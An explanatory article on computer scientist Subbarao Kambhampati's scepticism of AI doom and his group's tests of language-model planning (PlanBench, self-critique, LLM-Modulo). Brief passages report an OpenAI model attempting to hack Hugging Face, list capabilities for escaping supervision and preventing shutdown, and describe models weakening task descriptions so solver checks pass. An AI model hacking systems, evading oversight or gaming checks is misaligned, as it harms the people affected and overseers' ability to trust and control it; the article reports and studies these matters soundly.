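# Subbarao Kambhampati's scepticism about AI doom and about planning and reasoning in language models

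## Who Kambhampati is and why he rejects superintelligence fears

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University (ASU). His field is automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI). Given a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions, a planner searches for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. A simple example is finding the moves a robot arm needs to rebuild a stack of blocks in a new order, one block at a time. When the university interviewed him in June 2017 for ASU News' *ASU professor*, Kambhampati had worked on AI for more than thirty years. His laboratory was studying "human-aware" AI, systems that work alongside people instead of replacing them. He was halfway through a two-year term (2016 to 2018) as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society.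 He was also a trustee of the Partnership on AI, through which Amazon, Facebook, Google DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and others work on shared practices and ethics guidelines.

As AAAI president, Kambhampati argued in public against the fear that AI will take over the world. People who hold that fear speak of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, in this case through AI. They usually have in mind superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Since 2022 he has also written about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and can therefore write text. He and his students have found that these models plan badly without help. He made his case against takeover fears between 2015 and 2017, years before the public had LLM chatbots, and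 based it on other grounds.

### How to talk about AI

In *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, a short statement for a panel on "Who Speaks for AI" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), Kambhampati (2015) complained that the press had jumped from calling AI a disappointment to announcing that it would take over. He blamed this partly on people outside the field and excited reporting, and partly on his colleagues, since much of the coverage of that conference had been about autonomous weapons. He thought researchers should frame the debate themselves and stress what AI does for society, instead of dwelling only on safety and security. He and his fellow organisers had already acted on this by choosing "Human-Aware AI" as the theme of the 2016 conference, knowing that a theme about stopping the risks of AI would have suited the mood of the media better.

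In the same statement he said that a professional society should not take policy positions on its members' behalf, and that its main job is to host informed debate among members, lawmakers and the public about all sides of a question. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to stress benefits. A society that teaches the public about the benefits of AI and plays down talk of its dangers has already favoured one side of the debate it is supposed to host. Perhaps Kambhampati meant only that AAAI should not endorse particular laws or bans, which would make the two pieces of advice compatible, but he did not say so.

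In 2016, the year Kambhampati became its president, AAAI responded to a White House request for comments on AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a collection by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, reprints part of the response. Writing for AAAI, Stephen Smith told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it in a recent book, and that false perceptions of threat were no reason to curtail research. He also called for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. He regarded loss of control as a real problem of the kind that engineers of other automated systems already face.

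### Far-fetched, and a distraction

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* carried replies from researchers, including Kambhampati. He thought Musk was needlessly alarmist and the AI takeover scenarios were "rather far-fetched". He believed Musk's "megaphone" was distorting public debate about the effects of AI on society, though he did not object to a small set of people thinking about takeover scenarios.

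He told Byron Reese on the podcast Voices in AI, also during his presidency, that he saw no technical basis for Musk's worry. He also saw no reason to think that Musk, though impressive in other fields, had a special ability to predict the future of AI. Whenever Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke, he said, the news filled with stories about robots taking over. He gave the recent example of a false story that Facebook had shut down its chatbots because they had developed a secret language. He called the fascination with superintelligence "a huge distraction" from the effects that AI was already having.

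Kambhampati did not rule out machines reaching the human level. As a graduate student he had read outsiders' arguments that AI was impossible, and he mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose, who offered a proof. During his career he saw opinion swing to the belief that machines would become superintelligent and rule the world. His own view lay between the two. When Reese asked whether a machine could master human creativity, Kambhampati said he knew of no argument against it. He expected creativity to be harder and slower to automate than other things, but he would not be surprised if a computer one day wrote a symphony that people enjoyed. He also did not think engineers had to understand the brain first, just as aircraft designers did not need flapping wings. He was much less patient with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the idea of a machine that matches people across the whole range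 of mental tasks. He doubted that anyone had defined it well, and said that technical researchers mostly associated the term with "crackpots".

If nothing in principle keeps machines from the hardest human skills, as Kambhampati's concession about creativity implies, then "far-fetched" can only mean that a takeover is a long way off or unlikely for some other reason. One possible reason comes from the podcast, where he used the term "example closure" for people's expectation that someone who does one thing well can also do related things. This expectation fails for machines. An image classifier that can sort pictures into thousands of categories may mistake a school bus for an ostrich after a change to the picture that no human eye can detect. One impressive performance is therefore poor evidence of general ability, and a demonstration doesn't justify inferring superintelligence. But this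 gives no reason to think general ability will not come. Brittle machines also bring their own dangers, and when discussing weapons Kambhampati worried more about "stupid autonomy" in military systems than about adding intelligence to them.

### Jobs, bias and the right to an explanation

He wanted people to discuss more immediate problems. He took a middle position on jobs. He expected routine work, whether manual or mental, to disappear, and he did not trust the comforting rule that new jobs always replace old ones, so he thought governments should prepare to retrain people such as truck drivers. He also pointed out that a search for pictures of a professor returned almost only white men. A system that learns from such data will treat the present state of society as the right one. He praised the news organisation ProPublica for showing that predictions of which offenders would reoffend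 were biased. He also favoured the European Union's data protection rules, which would let people ask why an algorithm had refused them a mortgage. He admitted that nobody yet knew quite what a good explanation from a machine would be, since people often make up their own explanations after the fact.

Kambhampati told ASU News that there would be "many fewer radiologists" because machines were already better at reading X-rays, and on the podcast he advised mothers not to let their children take up the profession. He gave no date or figure, so a rise in the number of radiologists in 2025 or 2026 would count against his forecast without refuting it. His reasoning is also open to question, because reading certain X-rays well is a narrow skill, and by his own argument about example closure, a machine that can do it can't necessarily do the rest of the job. The White House report on AI that he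 liked to cite gives an example of people and machines doing better together. An AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent when detecting cancer in images of lymph node cells, and a human pathologist had one of 3.5 percent, but together their error rate was 0.5 percent. Kambhampati's own laboratory was working on such partnerships.

### What the experts and the White House thought

To show that superintelligence was remote, Kambhampati told Reese that AAAI had polled its elected fellows on when they expected human-level AI. He recalled that the median answer was "something like fifty to seventy-five years" and that some fellows thought it would take much longer.

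The published poll of the fellows does not contain that figure. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the wording and the results. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. The median answer was therefore "more than 25 years", which has no upper limit, so the median could be 50 to 75 years, or equally 30 or 300. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than human-level AI. Kambhampati may have meant a different poll, but if he meant Etzioni's, he misremembered both the question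 and the answer.

Kambhampati was wrong about what the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI covered. Inverse reported him as saying that it had left out worries about superintelligence because they were not a valid concern. But the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems until machines are far ahead of people. It mentions the possible result that humans lose control of their destiny or die out, then concludes that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

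That conclusion matches Kambhampati's priorities, though the council did not dismiss the worry as invalid and thought that prudence required some attention to it. It ranked the worry low because it thought that general AI was at least decades away and that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the long-term ones. Both reasons depend on when general AI arrives. The officials who signed the covering letter thought it very unlikely that machines would reach broad human-level intelligence within 20 years (before 2036). A government that expects such machines within a few years may need different policies depending on whether the fears are justified. The council also cited a survey with much earlier dates than Kambhampati's median. As MIRI noted,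 half of the AI researchers who answered it thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Etzioni had used his poll to argue that experts do not regard superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered him in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of what they wrote applies to Kambhampati as well. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, whereas Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll but was still worried.

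Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant risk can still call for work now, as climate change does even though its worst effects are decades away. They also distrusted confident statements that a technology will never arrive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell answered the complaint that people worried about AI forget its benefits by saying that an engineer who studies reactor meltdowns has not forgotten cheap electricity. The same answer applies to Kambhampati's 2015 advice.

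Dafoe and Russell also supplied the technical basis that Kambhampati could not find in Musk's warnings. People may specify a machine's objective badly, and if the machine is better than they are at pursuing objectives, it may do things they did not foresee and cannot undo, even without malice or consciousness. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960, and Dafoe and Russell listed Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among others who had warned of the risks, so it is hard to argue that the worry came from celebrities outside the field. Kambhampati did not address this argument in either of his 2017 discussions of Musk.

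The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. They differ over how many people should study the dangers of AI, how soon, and how loudly to warn about them. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about when looking 50, 100 or more years ahead, and Kambhampati accepted that a few people should study the question.

### Three public texts of 2023

The success of chatbots revived the dispute on a larger scale. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed the letter, including Russell, Musk and two well-known planning researchers, Hector Geffner and Dana Nau.

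By 1 May, nineteen current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI had published their own letter, in what they called a balanced tone. Kambhampati signed it. He also helped to draft it, according to *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, a news digest from ASU's Fulton Schools of Engineering. The presidents praised what AI had done for medicine, weather forecasting and the study of proteins. They named risks close to those Kambhampati had listed in 2017: errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They asked for more research on safety and on short-term and longer-term effects, and for university access to company models. They proposed no pause and did not mention extinction.

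The third text was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released on 30 May. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Signing the AAAI letter does not show what a person thinks about extinction. Bart Selman, a past president of the society, signed all three texts, and Eric Horvitz, another past president, signed both the AAAI letter and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Kambhampati's own remarks that spring were about disinformation. He said that chatbots cannot guarantee that what they write is true but can make it sound credible, so they could spread falsehoods persuasively. A brief search of web and news coverage from 2023 to 2026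 found no comment by him on the extinction statement or on extinction risk. The search did not cover his talks, papers or social media posts, so it does not show what he now thinks.

Others repeated the charge of distraction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered the statement on the day it came out, arguing that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. That September the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the British government had built its coming AI summit around "safety", a word often tied to superintelligence, rather than around democracy, privacy or labour. This is fair evidence that talk of superintelligence can shape an agenda, but it doesn't show that such talk diverts money or laws from present harms. The agenda also proved easy to change. Policymakers had moved away from existential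 risk by the Paris summit of 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Brookings welcomed the move for the time being, but wanted policymakers to understand the threat as general AI drew nearer. The Center for AI Safety had itself insisted that present harms needed attention too.

### The debate in autumn 2026

The argument reached a new audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey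 Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, had estimated 10 to 20 percent. These numbers are personal judgements, and Axios noted that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But Kambhampati's point about Musk's lack of expertise does not apply to these researchers, who build the systems or laid the groundwork for them.

A similar distrust of widely publicised AI warnings persists. In Iowa PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called AI company leaders' warnings of catastrophe misleading and urged the industry to stop issuing them.

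Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who preceded Kambhampati as AAAI president and also signed the 2023 letter, approached the matter as an engineer. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published on 26 November, he called "rogue AI" a defensible name for an OpenAI model's attempt to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Old computer viruses still circulate on the internet, he said, and AI systems could build programs that persist in the same way, beyond anyone's control. If an agent depends on a language model, the provider can stop it by cutting off access, but this would require each agent to have a cryptographic identity, and at present agents carry only access keys. He also faulted OpenAI for poor monitoring. He had learned from decades of work on safety-critical systems that no automation runs safely without a human organisation around it to find its failures early,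 and he dismissed the hope of fully autonomous agents as a "pipe dream". This danger does not require superintelligence, and it is much the same loss of control that Smith had described for AAAI ten years before.

How far current systems are from a takeover is partly a technical question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, did not consider today's systems capable of causing humanity to lose control, though some agents had recently acted on their own in malicious ways. To do so, AI would have to become much better at making and following long plans without human help. It would also have to get into systems that act on the real world, conceal what it was doing, escape supervision and stop people from switching it off. Kambhampati has spent his career studying planning.

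## Tests of language models on planning problems, 2022 to 2024

In the summer of 2022 Kambhampati's group at ASU began testing whether language models can plan. Other researchers were crediting the models with many kinds of reasoning, often based on anecdotes or on everyday tasks where nobody could tell planning from recall. The group built a test set called PlanBench, taking its problems from the International Planning Competition, in which researchers compare planning programs. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes about 26,250 prompts of eight types. Two types ask for a plan, either any plan that works or the most efficient one. The other six test related skills, such as judging whether a given plan will work or repairing one after an unexpected change. The problems involve either moving blocks on a table or delivering packages by truck within cities and by plane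 between them ("logistics").

### A blocks problem worked through

A robot hand holds one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack a block from another, or stack a block on another. It can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear (nothing sits on top of it), and it can stack a block only on a clear one. Suppose that C sits on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

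1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a planner that completes either part before starting the other has to undo its work. If it begins with A on B, it moves C to the table and stacks A on B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it begins with B on C, it can stack B there at once, while C is still on A, but then A is at the bottom of a pile of three, and the planner has to take B off C to reach it. The working plan moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research. Many planners of the early 1970s failed on it, but modern ones handle it easily.

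### Checking the plan and changing the names

A program can check such a plan. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. PlanBench translates the model's sentences into formal commands and passes them to a validator. For "unstack C from A", the validator confirms that C is on A, that C is clear and that the hand is empty. It then records that the hand holds C and that A is clear, and deletes the facts that no longer hold. It rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions fail, so a plan that opened with "pick up A" would fail immediately. If every action passes, it checks that the goal holds at the end. A plan can pass even if it is longer than necessary. In one printed example, GPT-4 used six actions where four would do, and the answer counted as correct.

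Blocks problems are old textbook examples, so a model could get one right by remembering something similar. To make remembering less useful, the group wrote a "mystery" version with the same rules but different words. Picking up became "attack", putting down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". A clear block had the property "province", a block on the table had "planet", and an empty hand was "harmony". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reprints a prompt in which an attack requires "Province object, Planet object, Harmony". In this version, the plan above would begin by feasting C from A and succumbing C. Another version replaced the words with random strings of letters and digits.

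The prompt still states every rule, so the renamed problem has the same solutions. A classical planner, a search program that works from a formal description, does not use the names' meanings and does equally well on both versions. Renaming does remove the cues used by a system that relies on recalling familiar text. Drew McDermott had introduced renamed problems into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the programs did not depend on knowing a particular domain.

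### What GPT-4 scored

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 problems with three to five blocks and 200 logistics problems, with a single attempt at each. These are the results for prompts in ordinary English:

| Prompt | Blocks, plain | Blocks, misleading words | Blocks, random strings | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
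| Rules and one solved example | 206 of 600 (34%) | 26 of 600 (4%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Rules only | 210 of 600 (35%) | 1 of 600 (0.2%) | 0 of 600 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Example with its reasoning written out | 214 of 600 (36%) | 54 of 600 (9%) | not given | not given |

Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's average success rate as about 12 percent. This matches the mean of the eight scores in the top two rows. Half of those scores come from renamed problems, so the average does not show the most important contrast, between the original problems and the renamed ones. An earlier version of the paper, which did not include GPT-4, reported an average of about 3 percent.

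GPT-4 scored lower in the renamed column than in the plain one, and they concluded that it was matching patterns, since changing the names should not affect reasoning. Results from newer models at first strengthened their case. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, given only the rules, solved 356 of the 600 plain problems and none of the renamed ones.

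The GPT-4 results appeared while the public was arguing about whether AI could cause human extinction. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) recalled joking that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stop it with a simple planning problem. The joke is now dated because later models score far higher. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 solved 92 percent of plain four-block problems and 18 percent of renamed ones.

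People did much better than GPT-4 on the plain problems. Of 50 participants who each tried one, 39 found a valid plan. The group reported no human scores for the renamed version, which people would surely find harder too. Someone who makes mistakes with rules about provinces and harmony may still be able to plan, so a drop in the score doesn't by itself prove that a system only recalls. But the unfamiliar wording is a less convincing explanation for a drop as large as GPT-4's. A patient person with pencil and paper could translate the words back into blocks, and would presumably solve a larger share of the problems than GPT-4, which solved one in 600.

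Accuracy on renamed problems also depends on the names chosen. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 15 sets of names on QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent. It did worst when the new names suggested a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. A renamed test therefore partly measures how much the new meanings distract the model. Distraction does not explain why GPT-4 also failed when the names were random strings, which have no meaning.

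Low scores do not show that a task is beyond language models altogether. *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), which came out in the same month as the GPT-4 results, tested whether GPT-4 could write a program to solve every problem in a domain, instead of writing each plan itself. (PDDL is the standard formal language for planning problems.) In the best runs, these programs solved all the test problems in six of seven domains. Removing the meaningful names left the score at or near 100 percent in three domains and reduced it to zero in the others. GPT-4 could evidently work out a general procedure for some planning problems, even though it was poor at writing plans directly.

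### Can a model correct its own plans?

Some researchers hoped to raise the scores by having models criticise and revise their own answers, since for many problems checking a solution is easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group doubted that this would help a system that produces its verdicts in the same way as its answers. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had GPT-4 attempt 100 plain blocks problems and judge each plan in a separate query. When it rejected a plan, its criticism went into the next request, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 with self-criticism and 88 when the validator did the judging. In the self-criticism test, it approved 38 of its 45 wrong final plans.

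GPT-4 had therefore done somewhat better with self-criticism, although the authors noted that the extra attempts might account for part of the gain. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added two other tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. They compared self-criticism with a sound verifier, a program that never passes a wrong answer. Each cell gives the number solved out of 100:

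| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier reports the first error | Same prompt up to 25 times, verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocks, plain | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Blocks, renamed | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Self-checking lowered three of the four scores, but two of the drops were only a few problems in a hundred and could be chance. The clear evidence of harm comes from graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings in a separate count. On every task except plain blocks, repeating the same prompt without criticism worked better than giving detailed feedback. Much of the benefit therefore came from having many guesses and a reliable checker, the combination on which Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design relies.

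Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later got a different result by changing the instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they told models from 2024 to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, decide whether they held and write down the resulting state, as a validator does. With sixteen solved examples in the planning prompt and a vote among five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent on plain blocks problems and from 22.3 to 37.8 percent on renamed ones. No outside program judged its plans while it worked on the test problems. On a set with up to seven blocks, a prompt without the instruction to verify each action raised accuracy only from 56.1 to 57.5 percent.

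Valmeekam and his co-authors had not restricted the form of GPT-4's criticism, so their experiment tested a looser kind of checking on an older model. Their result holds for that set-up, but the general claim that language models cannot improve by criticising their own plans does not hold, even for models of 2024. Kambhampati was right about one weakness, since approving a wrong plan was the most common checking error in the DeepMind experiments too.

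### Do worked examples teach a method?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write intermediate steps, often after showing it worked examples. Its supporters believed that a model could learn a procedure this way and apply it to new problems. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this on very easy blocks problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower in a stated order. The examples showed small problems, and the test towers ranged from 3 to 20 blocks.

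GPT-4 solved 3.8 percent of 261 problems about stacking blocks into towers when the prompt gave only the rules, while a classical planner solved all of them. Adding the words "let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's score to 5 percent, and an example with reasoning that would suit any planning problem raised it to 6.9 percent. GPT-4 solved 51.3 percent when given a procedure for all blocks problems (take everything apart, then rebuild) and 59.3 percent when given one that applied only to this kind of tower. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew taller, although the procedure for building them stayed the same.

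The authors concluded that the examples gave the models a pattern to imitate but did not teach them a method. The models' failure on taller towers supports this conclusion. The results give less support to the authors' further claim that only very narrow examples help. GPT-4 did nearly as well with the general blocks procedure as with the narrow one, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general one, scoring 37.1 percent against 24.5 percent.

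Stechly and colleagues also tested models on long arithmetic expressions made of single-digit steps. The models they checked got all 118 possible single steps right, yet GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. The researchers inferred that the failures did not come from accumulated small calculation errors and that the model had not learned the procedure. This does not quite follow, since a model can also make mistakes when it copies out the remaining expression or chooses the next step.

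The benefit of examples in a prompt depends heavily on their content. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tested the model DeepSeek V3 on finding a route between two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid. With 20,000 characters of complete solved routes in the prompt, it succeeded 9 percent of the time. When they had the model set out its reasoning like the record of a running program, it succeeded 33 percent of the time. Adding about 2,000 characters of corrections to single steps it had got wrong on practice problems, such as the legal moves from one square, raised success to 89 percent. A simulator had supplied the corrections beforehand, but the model had no help during the test.

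### Approximate retrieval and Clever Hans

Kambhampati explains the failures by saying that language models do "approximate retrieval". A model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, mixing pieces of many texts, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. He thinks this accounts for both the models' inventiveness and their errors. He compares approximate retrieval to answering the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may once have learned from this question how a candidate reasons, but now they mostly learn who has practised interview questions.

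He also distinguishes knowing about plans from assembling one. A model may know enough about weddings to list sensible things to arrange. Nobody carries out such a list exactly as written, so readers rarely notice when two steps conflict. In a blocks problem, all the difficulty comes from conflicts between steps.

Kambhampati's retrieval account fits the renamed tests well, but he sometimes applies it in a way that makes it hard to refute. His group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 blocks problems with their solutions, and its score rose from 1 percent to about 20 percent. He argued that even larger gains of this kind would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. If every improvement through training counts as better retrieval, no score on familiar problems could be evidence of planning.

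Renamed problems are a fairer test of the retrieval account because they could show it to be wrong. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that one specially trained model scored zero on renamed blocks problems, which is consistent with that account. The model tended to answer with the ordinary blocks actions, even when the prompt supplied the first step.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found contrary evidence in QwQ-32B by examining its internal representations, the patterns of numbers that stand for each word as the model works. Over a long solution, the representation of "attack", which stood for picking up, became more like those of the words used for the same action in other renamed versions of the problem. When the researchers inserted these refined patterns early in new attempts, accuracy rose from about 33 percent to as much as 43. The model QwQ-32B was built from showed a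 similar shift when it processed the same text. Retrieval tied to familiar wording would not produce these results, so at least some language models build up a problem's structure as they work through it.

Kambhampati also attributed some of the successes that others reported to the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof but was responding to unconscious cues from the questioner. A person who knows the answer can similarly guide a model by repeatedly telling it to try again. The model produces guesses, and the person decides which one is right and when to stop, often without meaning to steer it. Kambhampati credited the person with the result and pointed out that the method is of doubtful use to someone who cannot check the answer.

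An experiment in the GPT-4 paper tested people who did not know the answer in advance. Forty-eight participants solved a blocks problem with a plan suggested by GPT-4, and 49 solved one without. Valmeekam and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort, and three of the people with suggestions accepted a wrong one. The Clever Hans warning hardly applies to the DeepMind result, because on the test problems the model's own output determined when to stop, with no outside feedback on whether a plan was right. The researchers did put worked examples of checking into the prompt for the 89.3 percent score, and they made sure that the verdicts in those examples agreed with a validator.

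## LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with external checkers

After these tests, Kambhampati's group still saw a use for language models in planning. In their 2024 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they proposed LLM-Modulo, a design in which the language model guesses plans and other programs judge them. They took the name from "SAT modulo theories", a technique in which a general logic solver works with specialised ones. They argued against both people who believed the models could plan alone and people who used them only to translate problems from English into formal descriptions for a classical planner to solve. They thought the translation approach wasted the models' ability to produce plausible ideas on almost any subject.

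### The loop

The loop starts when the model receives a problem and replies with a complete plan. Programs called critics then examine the plan. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preference, such as whether a person watching a robot would understand what it was doing. A controller combines the criticisms into one message and asks the model for a new plan. The loop stops when every hard critic accepts a plan or after a set number of rounds.

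In the earlier three-block problem, C is on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The model might first propose to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. The validator, acting as a hard critic, passes the first two actions and stops at the third, because C is still on A. The message to the model might be: "Step 3, pick up A, is impossible. A must be clear, but C is on it. Please revise the plan." If the model then moves C to the table first, it produces the correct six-step plan and the loop ends. A plan that put C on B before moving it to the table would take eight steps. The validator would accept that plan too, and only a soft critic that checks for short plans would flag it.

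A critic may report only that the plan failed, name one error, list all of them, or suggest part of a better plan. The controller can also vary the prompt to steer the model away from ideas it has already tried. Kambhampati and colleagues kept people out of this inner loop, partly because prompting by hand takes too long and partly because of the Clever Hans effect.

### What the checks guarantee

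If the hard critics are sound and together cover every requirement, every plan the system returns is correct. If they are also complete, so that they never reject a correct plan, the system accepts the first correct plan the model proposes. But the model isn't guaranteed to propose one, so the system may use up its rounds and return no plan.

Repeated tries can still help a weak planner. If each try independently has a probability p of success, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.12, GPT-4's average on PlanBench, the probability of at least one success in fifteen tries is 1 − 0.88^15, or about 85 percent.

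The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is an idealisation. An average of 12 percent could also come from a model that always solves the same 12 problems in 100 and never solves the other 88, and then fifteen tries would be no better than one. Feedback may also make the tries dependent by improving the next guess. In the group's own tests, GPT-4 with up to fifteen rounds of feedback from the validator reached 82 percent on plain blocks problems and 70 percent on logistics. The 82 percent does not confirm the formula, because GPT-4 solved about 34 percent of plain blocks problems in a single try, and for that rate the formula predicts more than 99 percent. On renamed blocks problems, GPT-4 with feedback reached only about 10 percent because, as the group explained, it had trouble producing plausible candidates at all.

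### Who checks the rules?

Besides guessing plans, the language model can translate a plan into the format each critic needs, suggest which critics to use for a task, and help write their code. It can also draft the domain description, which lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and help a user fill in details missing from a request. Kambhampati and colleagues want an expert to review the domain description once per domain and the user to settle the missing details once per problem.

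The guarantee depends on these reviews. If the draft left out the rule that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up, the validator would accept the faulty four-step plan above. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in a system where a model writes the formal description and a solver does the planning. The solver checks plans against the model's description, so the model can make a task easier by weakening the goal or dropping a constraint. The trained model succeeded on 70.8 percent of PlanBench tasks by the solver's standard, but on only 66.3 percent when the description also had to be faithful to the original task. About one in sixteen of the successes counted by the solver therefore relied on an unfaithful description.

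### Measured gains

The position paper offered little evidence beyond the blocks and logistics results and a preliminary study of travel planning. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, ran a fuller test on four scheduling tasks. The first asks for a detailed travel itinerary with flights, meals and hotels, the second for a route through several cities on fixed dates, the third for a day of meetings with friends around a city, and the fourth for a free slot in several people's calendars. Each cell gives the percentage solved with one direct attempt, then with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo:

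| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itinerary (180 requests) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Multi-city trip (1,600) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting friends (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every score rose, though most remained far from perfect. On the itineraries, where people can score 100 percent, the best system still failed three times in four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also still failed most of the hardest problems. It went from 8 to 15 correct out of 200 trips through ten cities, and from 11 to 32 correct out of 100 schedules for meeting ten friends in a day.

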